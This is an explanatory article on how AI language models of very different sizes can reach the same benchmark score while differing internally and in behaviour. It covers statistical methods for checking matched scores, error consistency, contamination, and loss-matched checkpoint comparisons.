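# Same score, different internals: comparing AI models of different sizes that perform equally well

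## Why models of different sizes reach the same score

AI models of very different sizes often get the same score on the same test. In 2022, the smallest language model to score above 60% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects, had 540 billion parameters. By 2024, a model with 3.8 billion had reached that level, Scientific American reported. The comparison is loose because both models only had to score above 60%, not get equal scores. Still, with a more than hundredfold difference in size, the two models may differ in ways the exam does not measure, such as how they work internally, how they handle unfamiliar inputs, or what risks they pose.

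### Parameters, training and scores

Nearly all current AI models are neural networks, which turn an input into an answer through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers a network multiplies by and adds are its parameters, and training sets their values. A model's size is its number of parameters. In some large models, known as mixtures of experts, each piece of text passes through only a fraction of the network. Developers of these models report both the total parameters and the active parameters, which are those used for any one piece of text.

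A model does its arithmetic in layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result to the next layer. These intermediate numbers are the model's representation of the input. The steps from the input to the answer are the model's mechanism.

Training a language model usually starts with pretraining. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) over a huge amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters after each batch to improve the predictions. Pretraining loss is the average penalty for these predictions, and lower is better. If the model gives the true next token a probability of one quarter, the penalty is −ln(1/4), or about 1.39. At a probability of nine tenths, it is about 0.11. Fine-tuning is a later, shorter stage that uses chosen material, such as worked maths solutions or examples of good replies. Developers use the term "post-training"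 for everything after pretraining.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and accuracy is the share of tasks a model gets right. Two models form a matched pair when their scores on a specified benchmark differ by less than a margin stated in advance. Few studies compare such pairs. Most compare models of different sizes without matching their scores, so their results mix the effects of size with those of better performance.

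### How a small model catches up

More training data is the simplest way. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, start from a standard formula for the loss of a model with N parameters after training on D tokens:

L(N, D) = L₀ + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here L₀ is the loss that remains however large the model and its training set, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, the third is the extra loss from limited training text, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to real training runs. More data shrinks only the third term, so a small model trained on enough text can outperform a larger one trained on too little. Suppose the size term is 0.30 for the small model and 0.20 for the large one, and the large model's data term is 0.15. With unlimited text, the small model's loss would be 0.30 above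 L₀, lower than the large model's 0.35. If the large model's data term were only 0.05, its loss would be 0.25 above L₀, and the small model could not match it with any amount of text. Huang and colleagues caution that the formula may not hold in the limit of unlimited data, so this example is a guide rather than a proof.

Better data helps too. On *CyberCertBench* (2026), a test of the knowledge required for cybersecurity certificates, models of 14 to 32 billion parameters now compete with much larger models from earlier generations. The paper infers from the trend in scores that training methods, particularly data curation, are responsible. The trend is uneven, since Google's Gemma 3 models averaged lower than the earlier Gemma 2 models.

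In distillation, a small "student" model trains on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The teacher can supply its probabilities for every possible next word, or whole worked solutions, so each example carries more information than ordinary text, which shows only the word that came next. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs, but it may reach them by different steps. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) compared some models with their distilled or pruned versions (pruning removes parameters from a finished model) and found that the compressed versions usually had less capability per parameter than the originals.

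Post-training raises some scores far more than others. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) analysed thousands of open models released between 2022 and 2026, without matching them on score. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU that relies on knowledge, models fresh from pretraining already came close to the best post-trained ones. On hard competition maths they fell well short, so much of the best models' performance there came from post-training. The study also estimated how high the top 2% of 13-billion-parameter models score. Over the period, that figure rose from 0.03 to 0.94 on the maths test, but only from 0.15 to 0.52 on MMLU-Pro. A small model and a large one may therefore match on the maths test but be far apart on the knowledge test.

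A model can also do more computation per answer by generating a long chain of intermediate reasoning first. Each token in that chain requires another pass through the network, so a small model that reasons at length can use as much arithmetic as a large model that answers at once. On *JFinBench* (2026), which uses Japanese financial certification exams, every model with an adjustable effort setting scored higher, and cost more to run, when the effort went up. Parameter count and score were strongly correlated (0.82) across nine models with public parameter counts, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash outscored three models with about a trillion parameters while having roughly half as many. Post-training alone added 3.5 points to the score of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

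Small models may not have caught up as much as their scores suggest. The research group Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card match the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer.

### How fast the required size has fallen

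Xiao and colleagues proposed a way to measure the trend. They trained a series of small reference models and fitted a curve that predicts loss from size. They then used established open models to fit a second curve that predicts benchmark score from loss. Working backwards through both curves gives the number of parameters a reference model would need to reach a given score, which they call the effective parameter size. A model's "capability density" is its effective parameter size divided by its actual size. For example, a 2-billion-parameter model that scores like a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. In one of their comparisons, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released in February 2024, did as well as or better than Mistral-7B, released four months earlier, with about 35% of the parameters.

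The published version, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, covers 51 open models. Tsinghua University reports in *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* that the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halved about every 3.5 months between February 2023 and April 2025, or fell roughly elevenfold per year. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, found a similar rate by a cruder method. In leaderboard records for more than 5,000 open models, the size needed for an average score of 35% across six benchmarks fell about tenfold in a year. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that the least computation used to train a model that passed 15% on MMLU-Pro also fell, from about 10^23.1 arithmetic operations to about 10^21.4, a fiftyfold reduction. However, 15% is not far above guessing on an exam with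 up to ten options per question.

These rates depend on the benchmarks, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, and for factual recall the rate seems to be about zero. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 factual questions, many of them about very obscure facts, such as the founding years of little-known institutions. A model has to store such facts because it cannot work them out from others, and earlier research puts the storage capacity of language models at two to four bits per parameter. Li compared 100 open models, allowing for their size. If the densing law held for facts, accuracy at a fixed size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. The estimated rise was 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

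In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, two researchers reran the analysis from the first version of Li's paper and flagged 131 of its questions as ambiguous or wrong. They also showed that its headline estimates of the size of closed commercial models vary widely with the scoring rule, and Li agreed. The absence of improvement over time looks more solid, because it held under every variation they tried, including controls for vendor and model family.

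Huang and colleagues found a related limit for skills. They began with a toy network that learns many tasks at once but has room for only N features (a feature is a direction in the representations that responds to one recognisable concept). They proved that the best such network keeps the N features with the highest utility, which is how often the task appears multiplied by how much the feature matters to it. Suppose one task makes up half the data and another 0.25%, and in both the importance of successive features falls off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The first fourteen features of the common task then all have higher utility than the main feature of the rare one. A narrow network therefore fills its room with features for the common task and keeps none for the rare one.

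Huang and colleagues then pretrained real language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters, with novel tasks mixed into the text. As The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* describes, these tasks were number comparison and modular addition, at rates from about a thousand examples per batch down to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rare versions. In the small models, training on everything else kept erasing what they had learned from the rare examples. The models shared a training recipe and were not matched on score, so the experiment does not show what an equal-scoring pair would look like. It does suggest that such a pair could arise if a developer made a chosen task frequent enough in the training data for a small model to learn it. The small model would then match the large one on that task but still lack the other rare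 skills the large one had learned.

### Underspecification

Equal scores can hide differences that have nothing to do with size. For example, two programs might be trained to sort photographs into boats and cars, using photographs in which every boat is on water and every car is on a road. One program might rely on the object's shape and the other on the background, yet both could be right 98% of the time on new photographs of the same kind. Given a picture of a boat on a trailer on a motorway, the first program would answer "boat" and the second "car". The original test could not show which program relied on which cue, because shape and background always indicated the same answer.

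D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call the general problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many different models that do equally well on in-distribution data, meaning held-out data from the same source as the training data. The motorway photograph is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike the data the models trained on.

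D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is a forecast of an epidemic. The standard model has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the case counts determine only that difference. A model with β = 0.5 and D = 4 and another with β = 0.35 and D = 10 both give growth of 0.25 a day and fit the early data equally well. But the first predicts that about 15% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts about 36%. They show pairs of fits whose predicted peaks are orders of magnitude apart.

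They found the same thing with real data. They built 1,000 models from British genetic records to predict pressure inside the eye. The models differed only in which of several nearly interchangeable genetic markers each one used. All of them performed comparably on other British patients, but their performance varied widely on patients from other backgrounds. A model's rank in the first group was a poor predictor of its rank in the second (rank correlation 0.135).

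Neural networks can reach the same score and still behave differently even when they have the same inputs. Researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in their random starting point. The copies all scored around 75.9% on the standard test, within a fraction of a percentage point of each other, but their results diverged on tests built to stress them. The difference between two such copies is the seed baseline, and a difference between a small model and a large one is evidence about size only where it exceeds that baseline.

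### Two expectations and three questions

The convergence hypothesis holds that models which do well on thousands of varied tasks should come to resemble each other whatever their size, because there may be far fewer ways to do well on all of them than on one narrow test. The rival view is that models of different sizes still differ in ways the score doesn't measure. The work on obscure facts and rare tasks favours the rival view for material that seldom appears in the training data. It provides much less evidence about common material, where small and large models may well have learned the same things, so both views could be right about different parts of what a model does.

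Testing them means keeping three questions apart.

- Do the mechanisms differ?
- Does behaviour differ beyond the test?
- Does either difference change the risk?

Models can behave identically even if they work differently inside, just as two programs can sort a list by different methods and return the same list every time. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes similar outputs from similar internals. It compares eleven models of about 7 billion parameters each and finds that some have markedly different representations from the rest. However, the models were matched on size, not score, and different similarity measures often identified different models as the outlier.

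Two models with equal scores can also behave differently without differing in risk. For example, the larger model may know more museums' founding dates, which adds no danger. But if its extra knowledge is about how to culture a dangerous pathogen, regulating both models alike because they have the same benchmark score would be a mistake. A difference in mechanism can matter even before it affects behaviour, for instance if a method for monitoring one model's internal reasoning fails on the other.

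## Checking that two scores match and comparing the answers behind them

Suppose that a small model, A, and a large model, B, answer the same 1,000 questions, and each gets 800 right. Sorting the questions by which model got them right gives this table:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 700 | 100 |
| A wrong | 100 | 100 |

The totals are equal, but the models may still differ in general accuracy or fail on different questions. Readers can check both in the table.

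### How close the true scores are

The 1,000 questions are a sample of those a tester might have asked, and another sample would have given slightly different scores. We can estimate how much the gap could move by assigning each question a value of +1 if only A gets it right, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the gap between the models, (100 − 100)/1,000 = 0. Their variance is the average of their squares minus the square of their average, or 200/1,000 − 0² = 0.2. The standard error, the typical sampling error of the average, is √(0.2/1,000) ≈ 0.0141, or 1.41 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the true gap could plausibly be up to about 2.8 points in either direction.

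This is a paired interval because it takes into account that both models answered the same questions. Treating the two scores as unrelated gives a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for each model, 0.32 in total, and a wider interval of ±3.5 points. Pairing helps because both models tend to fail on the hard questions, so some of the random variation from the choice of questions cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends pairing because it improves precision without extra data.

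An interval that includes zero is often reported as "no significant difference", which is much weaker than showing that two models are equal. On a test of 100 questions, A might solve 14 that B misses while B solves 6 that A misses. The test would be too small for that 8-point gap to be statistically significant.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher sets a margin in advance and assumes the true gap is at least that large unless the data rule this out in both directions. At the usual 5% error rate, the models pass if the 90% interval lies inside the margin. For A and B, that interval extends 1.645 × 1.41 ≈ 2.3 points either way, so they pass at a margin of 3 points and fail at 2.

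A 1-point margin would require at least 0.2 × (1.645/0.01)² ≈ 5,400 questions, and that is enough only if the observed gap is exactly zero. Two equally accurate models will usually show some gap by chance, so giving them an 80% chance of passing requires about 17,000 questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) provides a similar formula for the more common task of detecting a difference, which lets testers calculate the number of questions in advance. Many benchmarks are far too short for tight margins. GPQA, a science exam, has 448 questions, so models that disagreed as often as A and B could not pass at any margin below about 3.5 points.

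Testers often save money by using only a small part of a benchmark, which makes it even harder to tell whether two models perform equally well. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, tried several ways of choosing the questions. With ten questions, no method correctly ranked two models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro at least 80% of the time. Reliable comparisons of models with similar scores often required 250 or more questions. With 25 questions, about half of the comparisons among 8-billion-parameter models were unreliable.

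Asking 1,000 questions ten times each gives less information than asking 10,000 different questions, because the ten answers to a question share the same difficulty. The software library *evalci* (2026) accounts for this by keeping all the answers to a question together when it estimates the error. If two models are chosen by searching a leaderboard for equal scores, the match should be confirmed on new questions, because some pairs will match only by luck.

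### Whether the models miss the same questions

A and B are both right or both wrong on 800 of the 1,000 questions, an agreement of 0.80. But two accurate models agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated. By chance alone, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the questions and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, for a total of 0.68. Kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the models fill:

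κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A κ of 0 means that the models agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and a κ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same questions. If A and B both scored 80% but never failed on the same question, κ would be −0.25.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced this measure in 2020 as "error consistency", to compare image classifiers with people. They argued that models with similar internal mechanisms make similar mistakes, so mistakes can give a rough indication of mechanism when the internals can't be inspected. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out two weaknesses. Error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even if the answers differ, and it ignores how confident each model is. If one model prefers the right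 answer by 51 to 49 and another prefers a wrong answer by the same margin, their predictions are nearly identical, but the measure treats them as disagreeing.

Their replacement, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), keeps the formula for κ but changes its inputs. For each question, observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each sampled from its own probabilities. Chance agreement assumes that unrelated models spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. With four options, A and B would both be right by chance on 0.64 of the questions and would share a wrong option on 0.04/3 ≈ 0.013, for a total chance agreement of 0.653.

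Suppose A and B are always fully confident. If they choose the same wrong option on all 100 questions that both miss, observed agreement is 0.80 and CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.42. If they never choose the same wrong option, observed agreement falls to 0.70 and CAPA to about 0.13. The table of right and wrong answers is the same in both cases.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 language models on MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it. The trend gives some support to the convergence hypothesis, but the compared models were matched roughly on accuracy and not on size,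 so the result does not isolate the effect of size. Errors in the answer key could also produce some of the trend, since two strong models that both give the true answer would both be marked wrong for the same option.

Similar mistakes can also distort the scores when another language model marks the answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 others without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after adjustment for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although on the multiple-choice version Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Two models with equal scores from such a judge may therefore score differently against an answer key.

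### How easy questions, guessing and averages hide differences

Questions that nearly every model gets right are of little use for comparing any two models. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, ran 31 models on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. On 17.3% of the problems, at least 90% of the models succeeded, and on another 9.8%, at least 90% failed.

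Suppose any model could answer 600 of the questions in the example. On the other 400, A and B would each score 50%, and the 95% interval for the gap between them would be ±6.9 points instead of ±2.8. Each cell of the table would hold 100 questions, so observed agreement and chance agreement would both be 0.5, and κ would be zero. The κ of 0.375 on the full test would have come entirely from the easy questions. Kappa corrects for the models' accuracy, but not for the mix of easy and hard questions.

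Guessing also brings scores closer together. On a four-option exam, a model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest scores k + (1 − k)/4 on average, so the gap between two models' scores is a quarter smaller than the gap in what they know. A model that knows nothing scores 25% and one that knows 4% of the answers scores 28%, a difference that could easily go undetected on a 1,000-question exam.

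Two models can also have the same average but opposite strengths. If A gets 90% in biology and 70% in chemistry, and B the reverse, they match on an exam with equal numbers of questions from each subject. On an exam with 70% biology questions, A scores 84% and B 76%. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, measured how evenly 36 models performed across the topics within 19 benchmarks, and found performance much more uneven on some benchmarks than on others. When they removed near-duplicate questions from the uneven benchmarks, overall accuracy often shifted significantly, including on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark. Two models that match on such a benchmark may do so only for its mix of questions.

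### Answer format and computation

Asking the same questions in another format can reveal differences between two models with equal scores. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) took open questions that models had answered wrongly and asked them again as multiple choice. Llama-3.1-8B picked the right option in at least three of four orderings of the options for 60% of the questions it had missed. Llama-3.2-1B did so for only 6%. The two models were not matched on score, but the result suggests that a small and a large model with the same score on open questions could score very differently on a multiple-choice version.

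Scoring software can also make mistakes. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) reports that strict scoring could not read 81% of the replies that Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (122 billion total parameters, 10 billion active) gave to school maths problems. Nearly all of those replies were bare answers, typically three tokens long, without the box that the scorer required. Marking such replies wrong could make a strong model look equal to a much weaker one.

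A model's score also depends on how much the tester lets it write before answering, even on tests of factual recall. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tested models on problems where a changed condition rules out the usual answer. When the limit on output length was raised, correct answers rose from 177 to 353 out of 432, and answers that hit the limit fell from 250 to 64. Gekhman and Herzig (2026) report in *Thinking to recall* that reasoning helps models retrieve even single facts, partly because the extra tokens allow more computation and partly because writing down related facts makes the right one easier to recall.

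Writing more can also make a model's answers worse. Hakim compared models of up to 10 billion parameters with models of at least 70 billion. The large models did better on 48.1% of the 1,485 problems, and the small models did better on 7.7% (115 problems), by 28.4 points on average. Hakim suspected that writing at length led the large models into errors, and tested this by giving the 115 problems to three small and four large models with three prompts: the standard prompt, one that asked for brevity (under 50 words for a maths problem, for example), and one that asked for the answer alone.

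| Prompt | Small models | Large models | Small models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 points |
| Brief | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 points |
| Answer only | 69.5% | 61.7% | 7.8 points |

On two of the five benchmarks, the large models overtook the small ones when answers were kept brief. They went from 13.1 points behind to 7.7 points ahead on the school maths problems of GSM8K, and from 27.3 points behind to 15.9 points ahead on the science and maths part of MMLU. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, the gap barely changed.

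The effect is probably smaller than these numbers suggest. Hakim chose the problems because large models had done badly on them, so some of the poor results were bad luck that a change of prompt would tend to undo. Hakim counts eleven large models but lists only four with 70 billion parameters or more, and with so few models some reversals on single problems will occur by chance. Hakim also acknowledges that these large models were unusually prone to long answers. Output stopped at 512 tokens, and the scorer marked any reply without a readable answer wrong, so brevity may have helped partly by letting models finish. Although the experiment did not match models on score, it is a good reason to test an equal-scoring pair under more than one prompt, since a single instruction about length can change a large model's score by many points and a small model's by very few.

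### Leaked questions and practice for the test

A model's training data may include test questions. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 questions were in A's training data and A answered all of them correctly. It would then have answered 650 of the other 850 correctly, or 76.5%, so its accuracy on new questions would be about 3.5 points below B's.

Developers look for leaks by comparing training data with test questions. Searching for identical text misses paraphrased questions and datasets derived from the benchmark, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough check that compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test questions, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meanings. Outsiders usually cannot run such a check because most developers do not publish their pretraining data.

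*From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026), which audited about 6 million training examples, distinguishes leaks, where a model is trained on a test's own questions, from practice on related tasks. A student who has worked through many multiple-choice papers has an advantage in a multiple-choice exam without having seen the exam. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call the equivalent for language models "training on the test task". They regard it as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but show that it can badly distort comparisons.

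Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 models that had only been pretrained, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and compared those trained before and after November 2023. They adjusted for pretraining computation rather than matching the models on score, and estimated computation as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. At equal computation, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on each test and was no longer statistically significant. The older models gained far more from the practice, presumably because the newer ones had already trained on similar material.

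Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, fine-tuning only some of the older models on the practice material gave them a lead over the rest of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, similar to the lead of the newer models. The lead disappeared when all the older models got the practice. In the second, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models had no advantage on ARC and HellaSwag when the scorer checked which answer the model gave the highest probability. Rewriting the same questions as multiple choice, with all the options listed, gave the newer models a large advantage. Practice with multiple choice would explain why the advantage depended on the format, but memorising the questions would not.

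In a matched pair, a recent small model may therefore equal an older large one because it has had more training on similar tasks. Fine-tuning both models on the same task data before testing them corrects for this. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, did this for 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks, and found that rankings then carried over better from one benchmark to another. On average, two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time without the fine-tuning and about 88% with it. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

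However, the choice of practice material can greatly affect a model's score. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small maths model on 1,000 examples from each of several datasets, and its accuracy on a standard maths test varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. The model first practises on that question, then trains on the benchmark's questions without their answers, earning a reward whenever its answer matches the majority of its own attempts.

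This method nearly closed an average gap of 27 points between a 7-billion-parameter base model and versions that developers had fine-tuned for reasoning. The versions of DeepSeek-R1 distilled from a stronger teacher kept an advantage, so some of their gains went beyond familiarity with the test. Models that practised on half of the questions did almost equally well on the other half, which suggests that training on the test questions caused little overfitting.

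Giving models equal practice before testing may also reduce developers' incentive to tune them for leaderboards. *Leaderboard Incentives* proves that, under mild conditions, tuning before testing leads to a stable outcome in which the ranking reflects the models' underlying quality. Current benchmarks, by contrast, give developers no stable best strategy.

A score from before fine-tuning measures how well a model performs as people will use it, while a score from after fine-tuning measures what it could do with preparation. Two models can match on one score and differ on the other, so anyone claiming they are equal has to specify which score they mean.

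### Answers within reach

Fine-tuning can uncover ability that a score misses, and so can letting the model try repeatedly. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Is Not Realization*, call a question "realized" if the model's default procedure answers it correctly, and "reachable" if at least one of a fixed number of attempts is correct. The share of reachable questions is not a score anyone could obtain in normal use, because picking out the correct attempt requires knowing the answer. Lucky guesses also raise this share. On a four-option question, eight random guesses include the right answer 90% of the time. Lucky guesses are much less likely to succeed on maths problems that require a written answer.

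On 150 GSM8K problems, Llama-3.1-8B answered 13.3% correctly by default and Qwen2.5-7B answered 22.7%. But with eight attempts at each problem, Llama found the correct answer to 44.7% and Qwen to 32.0%.

Training can raise a model's default score while reducing the share of problems it can solve in many attempts. Li and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-32B, which is the same model after reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct answers). The default score on 300 maths problems rose from 55.0% to 69.7%, but the share the model could solve in 200 attempts fell from 96.0% to 82.7%. That is a loss of 40 problems, and doubling the number of attempts did not recover them. In all four of their clean comparisons of this kind, every newly solved problem was one the original model could already solve in some attempts. In another model family, fine-tuning on worked reasoning raised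 both measures, so the pattern depends on the type of training.

The same results include two models of different sizes with roughly matching scores. DAPO-32B scored 69.7% by default, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before any reinforcement learning, scored 68.3%. But the larger model could reach only 82.7% of the answers, compared with 94.0% for the smaller one. Li and colleagues did not set out to compare these two models, and they matched test conditions only between each model and its own trained version. With 300 problems, the true gap in default scores could also be several points. The smaller model specialises in maths and the larger one had been through reinforcement learning, so training is a more likely cause of the difference in reachable answers than size. Still, the example shows that models with similar default scores can differ considerably in how many answers they can reach.

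Some wrong answers have a narrow cause. Li and colleagues collected questions on which a model ranked the correct option first but wrote a wrong answer. In six cases, with models from 0.5 to 31 billion parameters, switching off one block of the network corrected 68% to 92% of these errors. In a separate set of questions that the model had been answering correctly, it made at most 12% of the answers wrong.

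Two models that both score close to zero on a task may differ greatly in how close they are to being able to do it, which matters if the task is dangerous. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) briefly trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in pretraining, with reinforcement learning. A copy saved after 34 billion tokens improved by only 0.4 points on synthetic maths problems. A copy saved after 3,896 billion tokens started at 2.5% and gained 79.5 points on average.

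### The seed baseline

Suppose A and B match at the chosen margin and have a κ of 0.375. We can judge how much of their disagreement comes from size by comparing this κ with the seed baseline, here the κ between two training runs of A with different random starting points. If the baseline were 0.40, size would explain almost none of the disagreement. If it were 0.80, much of the disagreement would come from size or something else that differs between the models.

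Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, measured a seed baseline for language models' predictions. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If model P gives two possible next words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and model Q gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence of Q from P is

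0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.33 bits

Both models prefer the same word, so a test that counts only the top answer would show no difference. KL divergence can therefore detect differences that accuracy misses.

Kishino and colleagues estimated the divergence between models from the log-probabilities that each model assigns to 10,000 texts. From these values, they subtracted each model's average and each text's average. Half the mean squared difference between two models' resulting values approximates their divergence. They divided this by the average length of the texts to get bits per byte.

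The models compared were from Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes. Seven training runs of the 410-million-parameter model, differing only in their random seed, ended about 0.1 bits per byte apart. Models of different sizes, from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, were 0.15 to 1.7 bits per byte apart. Fine-tuning typically moved a model by 0.40 bits per byte, and storing its parameters with 8 bits of precision moved it by 0.44.

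Differences between sizes were larger than differences between seeds, but only slightly at the lower end. The models were not matched on pretraining loss, and larger Pythia models predict text better, so part of the distance reflects better predictions rather than a different way of reaching equally good ones. Subtracting each model's average removes an advantage that is the same for every text, but a larger model's advantage probably varies from text to text. Kishino and colleagues also had repeated runs for only the smallest of the five sizes, and larger models might vary more or less from seed to seed. Separating the effect of size from chance would take several runs at both sizes, with the models matched on loss or accuracy.

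## Matching models on training loss instead of accuracy

Comparing models at equal pretraining loss separates the effect of a larger model's size from the effect of its better predictions, which the Pythia comparison could not do. A large model's loss falls gradually during training and at some point passes a smaller model's final loss. Researchers who save copies during training, called checkpoints, can therefore pair an early checkpoint of the large model with a late one of the small model.

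### How a loss match works

Researchers should train both models on the same text, then measure their loss on the same held-out text, which neither model trained on. The models also need the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, because loss is an average per token. Suppose two models each get a total penalty of 40 on a passage. If one tokenizer cuts the passage into 20 tokens and the other into 25, the losses are 2.0 and 1.6, even though the models predict the passage equally well. Some papers report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2.0 is a perplexity of about 7.4.

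Loss is a finer measure than accuracy because every token of the held-out text contributes to it. If a model raises its probability for the right word from 1% to 20%, its loss on that word falls, but its accuracy may still be zero. Answer formats, scoring software and lucky guesses can all distort a benchmark score, but they don't affect loss.

Loss is an average, so two models with the same loss can still differ on a particular kind of text. Suppose 1% of the held-out tokens are maths. One model has a loss of 2.00 on everything. Another has 1.99 on ordinary text and 2.99 on maths, which also averages 0.99 × 1.99 + 0.01 × 2.99 = 2.00. The first model typically gives the right maths token a probability of e^−2.00, or 14%, and the second only 5%. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point, that the probability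 of a correct answer depends on the loss on that answer, which can differ from the average. Researchers therefore need to test whether models with equal loss have equal abilities.

### Early evidence that loss settles behaviour

Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, studied checkpoints of Meta's OPT models at six sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on the same data with the same tokenizer. They tracked whether the models were still getting better at predicting each token in a sample of held-out text. When they plotted these results against overall perplexity, the curves for different sizes largely overlapped, so models at a similar perplexity were making similar predictions. Perplexity also correlated with accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks, regardless of model size.

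Xia and colleagues also looked for exceptions, where a small model assigns text a higher probability than a large one does. Larger models still did better at predicting text with words randomly replaced and wrong answers to exam questions. The researchers found exceptions only by generating text from words that the 125-million-parameter model rated higher than the 30-billion-parameter model did. The results were grammatical but odd, such as "Fortunately, it wasn't all that great". Larger models assigned this text a lower probability, including models of sizes not used to generate it, and perplexity on it followed overall perplexity less closely.

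Du and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text, using 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens for each. About every 43 billion tokens, they tested a checkpoint on 12 benchmarks. On each benchmark, the three models fell on the same curve of score against loss. The correlation between loss and score was −0.99 on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. It was weaker (−0.83 to −0.90) on MMLU, GSM8K and their two Chinese counterparts, where all three models scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2.

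A mid-training checkpoint is not quite comparable with a finished model, because training usually ends with smaller and smaller adjustments that lower the loss further. Du and colleagues therefore also trained 28 models with 300 million to 6 billion parameters from start to finish, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. These largely fell on shared curves too. But they were all close to chance on the four hardest benchmarks, so we can't tell from them whether the result holds there.

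In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K. Fine-tuning raised weaker checkpoints above chance, and at a given loss it helped all three sizes about equally. In this family, then, models with equal loss performed about the same both before and after fine-tuning.

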